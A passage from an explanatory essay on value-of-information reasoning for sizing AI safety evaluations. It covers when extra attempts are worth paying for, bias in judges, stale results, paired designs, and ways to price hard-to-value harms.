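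Lakens has questioned whether such a rule differs from a significance test, since any cutoff can be converted into a p-value. Gelman replied in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* that the equivalent p-value changes with the costs, the prior evidence and the size of the study. In his example, an innovation costs $10,000, and the prior for its benefit is centred on zero with a standard deviation of $100,000. If a study's standard error is also $100,000, the company should adopt the innovation when the estimated benefit exceeds $20,000. A conventional significance test would require an estimate of about $200,000. In the running example, the 0.25-point cutoff is 0.3 standard errors from zero with 500 attempts and 1.4 with 10,800.

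Gelman acknowledges that decision analysis has many settings for a researcher to get wrong or manipulate. A developer that wants to release a model could assign a low value to harm. The stakes and the cutoff therefore belong in the written plan, alongside the effect size.

A result can also justify a decision without being accurate enough to publish as an estimate. When the cut is real and the developer adopts the training after a 500-attempt study, the observed cut averages about 1 point, twice the true cut. The developer can reasonably adopt the training but shouldn't tell customers that harm has halved.

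### When more attempts aren't worth buying

More attempts have little value if no likely result would change the decision. Suppose a real cut were worth $200,000 instead of $50,000, while adoption still cost $25,000. The developer should then adopt the training unless there is strong evidence that the training doesn't work. A study with 500 attempts per model almost never produces evidence that strong, so it would be worth less than $50. The 10,800-attempt study would be worth only about $7,700, less than in the $50,000 case.

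The decision may also be fixed for other reasons, such as a release date. Zhang and Esposito (2026) use a formal model in *Reliability of AI Agents* to show that an evaluation has no value if its findings can't affect repairs. In their study of an AI agent that interviews job candidates, evaluation results arrived about every two weeks for five months, but the company updated the live agent only three times in that period. This suggests the company was short of repairs rather than information, although it may have been bundling its changes.

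Evaluation results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the company could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it did around its largest update. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks. A developer that expects to change its model next month should not pay for the precision it would need if it were relying on the results for a year.

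Bias in the judge is another reason to stop adding attempts. If the judge flags too few of the new model's replies because of their style, useless training can appear to cut harm by 0.49 points, as in the earlier example. A developer unaware of this would get about $2,100 of value from 10,800 attempts per model, less than from 500 attempts with a perfect judge. With 100,000 attempts, the value would fall to about $20, because the developer would adopt the training almost every time whether or not it worked. Human checks of the flagged replies would be a much better use of the money.

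Human judges can cause the same problem. Two of Zhang and Esposito's reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations when scoring the same batches of interviews, which is more than the 0.53 the agent improved over the whole period. Scoring more interviews would not have removed that difference.

Improving the design is sometimes cheaper than running more attempts. If the two models' outcomes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, testing both on the same 500 prompts raises the study's value from $2,900 to about $4,000 with no extra attempts. Reusing old data can save even more. The developer in the running example already has 20,000 scored attempts on the current model. With those, about 6,700 attempts on the new model give the same precision as 21,600 new attempts on both. At $1 an attempt, this larger study would have a net value of about $3,500, which beats the 500-attempt study.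 The old data are only usable if the attacks, judge and servers haven't changed, so the team should rerun part of the old test to check.

Shortcuts designed for ranking models are less useful here. Hugging Face describes a method that shrinks a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. That may be accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but the error is about four times the reduction the developer hopes to detect.

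The developer can also buy attempts in batches. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* recommends collecting more data only while the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose the new model produces five fewer harmful outputs in the first 500 attempts per model. Based on that difference alone, the probability that the cut is real rises from 50% to about 63%. Another 1,500 attempts per model would then be worth about $2,300. The developer should stop if attempts cost $1 each, for a total of $3,000, but continue if they cost 5 cents each, for a total of $150.

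### Harms that are hard to price

A developer that stops at 2,000 attempts per model has decided that the next 8,800 aren't worth their cost. Lakens points out that researchers reveal such trade-offs through their actions even when they never state them, while accepting that the value of information is notoriously difficult to calculate. Many people would object to putting a dollar value on severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon, but writing down the stakes lets others challenge the developer's decision.

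The developer often doesn't need an exact figure. If a real cut were worth $2 million, adoption at $25,000 would be an easy choice, and the 10,800-attempt study would be worth only about $4,000. Perfect knowledge would still be worth $12,500, because it could only save the cost of adopting useless training. When a harm is terrible and the safeguard is cheap, the developer should adopt the safeguard and spend the evaluation budget on something else. This changes if the safeguard would replace another one, or if the decision is whether to release the model, because a wrong answer could then cause the severe harm. For a release decision, the developer needs only the ratio of the losses from the two possible errors to set the required evidence, as in the calculation for rare harms.

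The developer can also measure value in something other than money. *Determining sample size in a personalized randomized controlled (PRACTical) trial* expresses the adverse outcomes that a trial would prevent as a percentage of those that perfect information would prevent. On that scale, the three studies in the running example score 23%, 44% and 82%.

A developer can also measure costs in prevented harmful outputs. Suppose the real cut would prevent 5,000 harmful outputs, and the $25,000 needed to adopt it could prevent 2,500 if spent on other safety work. The 10,800-attempt study is then worth about 1,030 prevented outputs. At $1 an attempt, the study costs $21,600, which could prevent 2,160 outputs through other safety work, so the developer should spend the money on that work instead. This comparison requires an estimate of what other safety work achieves, but not a dollar value for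 a harmful output.

When even that is impossible, Bacchetti suggests a rule based only on costs, which is to choose the sample size that minimises the total cost divided by the square root of the sample size. If set-up costs F and each attempt costs c, the best total number of attempts is F/c, which means spending as much on attempts as on set-up. With $2,000 of set-up, the developer would run 20,000 attempts per model at 5 cents each, or 1,000 at $1 each. Bacchetti considers the rule most justifiable for new questions about which little is known. The rule ignores how serious the harm is, so a developer with even a rough idea of the stakes should use that instead.
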